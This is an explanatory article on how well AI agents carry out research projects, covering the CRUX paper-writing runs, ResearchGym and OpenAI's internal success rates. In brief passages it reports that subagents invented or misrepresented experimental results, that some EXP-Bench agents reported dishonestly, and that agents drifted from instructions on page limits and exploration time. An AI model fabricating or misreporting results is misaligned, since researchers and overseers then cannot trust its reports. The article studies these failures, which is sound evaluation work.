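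The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and access to the open web. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers, including a second copy of the model that was given only the finished paper. The evaluations belong to the CRUX series, and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists documenting human interventions among the series' norms. *Transect* (2026), which re-analyses one of the runs, reports that a person was on call for operational problems but did not direct the research.

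Both papers got clear rejections:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The agents did much better at the engineering. They repaired crashing graphics servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced scripts that reproduced their results. Apart from one bug in OpenClaw, they solved every technical problem themselves. Before the runs, nine of the 11 project collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

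The agents also reported their results honestly, unlike some agents on EXP-Bench. In five cases, a subagent (a helper the main agent started) invented or misrepresented results, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft.

### Which parts of the research failed

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures. Only some of them fit the stages that EXP-Bench grades.

| Failure | Example | Nearest stage |
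|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what counts as good research | Testing ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets | Design and conclusion |
| Uncreative responses to problems | Answering criticism with caveats and narrower claims | Redesign after the results |
| Failure to backtrack | Rejecting six approaches within 14 hours, then keeping the same direction for days | None |
| Poor awareness of resources | Finishing with more than half of the model budget unspent | None |
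| Instruction drift | Exceeding the page limit and cutting the exploration period short | None |

The original researchers on both papers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents then rejected these ideas on weak evidence and settled for less ambitious ones. In the personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

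The TabPFN run also ended with a bad conclusion. After a few detectors based on the model's internal workings failed, the agent concluded that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. EXP-Bench's conclusion score doesn't measure this kind of reasoning.

The agents could propose a first design and implement and run experiments, but they struggled to revise the design based on the results and to draw a conclusion that the evidence supported. A grader who marks each stage separately may never see how well an agent decides when to return to an earlier one.

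The AI reviews suggest that the agents had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it. The copy of the model that read only the finished TabPFN paper objected that six failed statistics don't prove the general claim, which was also Nguyen's main criticism. As the author, the model didn't act on this objection. This kind of self-review never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds of revision.

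This resembles the pattern an isolated-part test is designed to detect, but it is only suggestive, because recognising a flaw is easier than fixing it. Both papers were also bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive. Kirgis and colleagues could give a fresh agent the failed results and the criticism and ask only for a better experiment. If its proposals were good, the original agent's trouble would be with applying the skill of designing better experiments during a long project.

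### A second model and other explanations

To check whether OpenClaw had caused these problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent also ran experiments too small to support its claims and made no new contribution. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It had already spent most of the money when it began testing its best candidate at scale. However, it did find a real dataset with a shift in the data, whereas the first agent had mostly created artificial shifts.

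The repeat makes it less likely that a fault in one scaffold explains the results, but it covers only one question. The study's larger weakness is that it has no human comparison. The original authors had months and used far more computing time, and many researchers would also fail to produce a NeurIPS paper in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the OpenClaw agents left much of their budget unused and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. That is a good answer to the claim that more time would have helped, but it doesn't show how well a person would have done.

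The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and interpretation. Still, the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, so bias is unlikely to fully explain the rejections.

Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

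### Papers without their method

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) replaced the human reviewer with a measurable goal. The team took the code of five award-winning or highlighted conference papers from 2025 and removed the new method each paper had introduced. They kept the datasets, the evaluation scripts and the baselines, which are older methods used for comparison. The agent had to invent a method that beat the baselines. The team also put the original methods back to check that they still gave roughly the published results, so every task was known to have a solution.

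Each project has one main sub-task and several others, usually the same method on another dataset, for a total of 39. An agent running on GPT-5 attempted each project three times, with 12 hours and $10 per run. The results depend heavily on what counts as success:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs with a valid result on the main sub-task | 12 of 15 |
| Average share of sub-tasks with a valid result | 26.5% |
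| Runs that beat the strongest baseline on the main sub-task | 1 of 15 |

The 95 per cent interval for one success in 15 runs is 0.2 to 32 per cent, even if the runs are treated as independent.

The successful run was on explaining the predictions of time-series models. On one measure it also beat the published method, scoring 0.589 against 0.463. On the second it scored 0.525, below both the published method (0.602) and the baseline (0.573). Relative to the published scores, the agent averaged about 7 per cent higher across the two measures. The run is good evidence that an agent can occasionally complete a whole research project, though the baseline would be the better choice for a researcher who cared about the second measure.

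The fall from 26.5 per cent of sub-tasks to one run in 15 has a different cause from the similar-looking gap on EXP-Bench. A sub-task counts as complete when it has a valid result, however bad. In another test on the time-series project, Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex completed every sub-task, but its score on the main one was only 17 per cent of the published result. An agent can therefore complete every sub-task without succeeding at the project, so the product rule can't predict one rate from the other.

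Results also varied widely between runs of the same task. On a project about learning new image classes without forgetting old ones, the best of three runs reached an accuracy of 80.4 per cent, close to the baseline's 86.8. The average was only 30.8, so the other two runs must have averaged about 6 per cent. A single run is therefore a poor measure of what such an agent can do, and an even poorer predictor of its next result.

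### Supplying the missing idea

Garikaparthi and colleagues then gave the agent a short description of the original method's main idea, without code or settings. This is a partial version of an isolated-part test. If the agent's only problem were finding a good idea, it should match the published results with this description.

The research agent didn't beat the strongest baseline on any project. One project involved training a program to generate extra practice data for another agent that learns by trial and error. The research agent's plan described the idea correctly, but its generator never produced any data, and the final result was under 2 per cent of the published one. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution was a bigger obstacle than ideas.

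The hint may have helped more than this suggests. The average result rose from 39 to 53 per cent of the published score, and the share of completed sub-tasks rose from 26.5 to 56.2 per cent. Part of that gain could be luck, because there were few hint runs and results varied widely between runs. The results do show that a good idea was not enough, since the agent still had to turn it into a working method.

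The CRUX agents showed the opposite pattern: they did the engineering well but made poor research decisions. They used a later model and had a budget of $3,000 instead of $10, so the main obstacle may have moved from execution to judgment as models improved. But the tasks differ too much to be sure, because ResearchGym supplies a score that the agent can check at any time, while the CRUX agents had to decide what would count as a good result.

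In more than 20 runs on ResearchGym's image-class project, the agents proposed essentially the same method with variations, although the task left the approach open. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run for each project another 12 hours and $10, the results didn't improve. The agents mostly used the extra time for retries.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has data on a much larger scale, from the tasks its own researchers give to agents. The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises them:

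| Kind of task | Period | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

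These are estimates, because nobody grades most of this work. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), describes the earlier method. An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure when it could determine the outcome, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison.

Leaving out uncertain cases could matter a lot. Suppose the classifier labels a fifth of the tasks uncertain and 46 per cent of the rest successful. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 37 per cent, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 57 per cent, if they all succeeded.

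OpenAI cautions that the rise since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate, as well as improvement in the agents. If researchers learned not to delegate tasks that agents do badly, the success rate would rise even with the same model. They may also have started to delegate harder tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

OpenAI's rates are much lower than some forecasts suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares two estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimate extrapolated from METR's benchmarks is 33 times the one from OpenAI's internal data. Part of the difference could arise because OpenAI doesn't count a task as unaided when a researcher steps in early, even if the agent would have managed alone. Benchmarks have no such interruptions. But a factor of 33 seems too large for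 this to explain fully, and real research tasks are probably also messier than benchmark tasks.

### A project that needs every kind of task

OpenAI's September report notes that progress depends on all the steps going right together. The success rates are for separate tasks, though, so they don't show how often an agent could complete a series of them.

Take a hypothetical project with six tasks, all of which must succeed at the first attempt. At 46 per cent each, and independently, the agent would complete 0.9 per cent of such projects. If five of the tasks were as easy as monitoring (79 per cent) and one as hard as the serving code (25 per cent), the chance would be

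$$0.79^5 \times 0.25 \approx 7.7\%$$

The average success rate across the six tasks in the second project is 70 per cent. If each task independently had a 70 per cent chance of success, the agent would complete all six 11.8 per cent of the time. The actual rates are uneven, which makes the chance of completing the whole project lower still. The serving code alone limits the agent to completing at most a quarter of such projects.

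Real projects are less strict than this, because a team can try again. With five independent attempts, an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time would succeed at least once in 76 per cent of cases. But someone has to recognise the successful attempt, and AutoExperiment's results show that agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, so their attempts are not independent.

The calculation also leaves out the work that researchers don't delegate. In September, OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. These cover more than EXP-Bench's four stages, but the figures measure the amount of text the agents produced in each phase, not its quality. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the output. The people interviewed for the November report also criticised the agents' research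 judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This fits what the reviewers found in the CRUX papers. However, the interviewees credited Codex with helping to generate key insights for the training of GPT-6.2 Astra, so agents do contribute ideas when people choose among them.

### What one person's help can change

In practice, a researcher can check the agent's work before it goes on to the next stage. If the stages are independent and the agent gets one of them right with probability $p$, a person who makes sure of that stage multiplies the chance of completing the project by $1/p$. Help is therefore worth most where the agent is weakest. In the project with five easy tasks and one hard one, the chances are:

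| Where the person helps | Fixes half of the failures | Fixes every failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| One of the 79% tasks | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| The 25% task | 19% | 31% |

The gain is smaller if failures tend to occur together, because a run with one bad stage then usually has others. For example, if a person had repaired one criterion in each of AstaBench's Hard tasks, Qiushi Engine's complete-experiment rate would have risen from 10 to 30 per cent, leaving 28 of the 40 tasks incomplete.

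OpenAI's September report gives a rough idea of how common such help is. Over the previous six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate including these tasks is therefore more than double the rate for tasks completed without help. The agents would probably have completed some of the assisted tasks alone, so the interventions may have raised the success rate by less than this.

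People working with agents may already be speeding up research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, although it had no controlled comparison.

Help has to address the stage that is holding the project back. Kirgis and colleagues asked both CRUX agents to rewrite their papers more clearly, but the reviewers still complained about the writing and, more seriously, about the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues also extended the deadline by a day, and the personas agent used part of it for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed. Nobody told the agents early on that their datasets were too small or that they should return to a better idea, so it is unknown whether one such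 piece of advice would have been enough.
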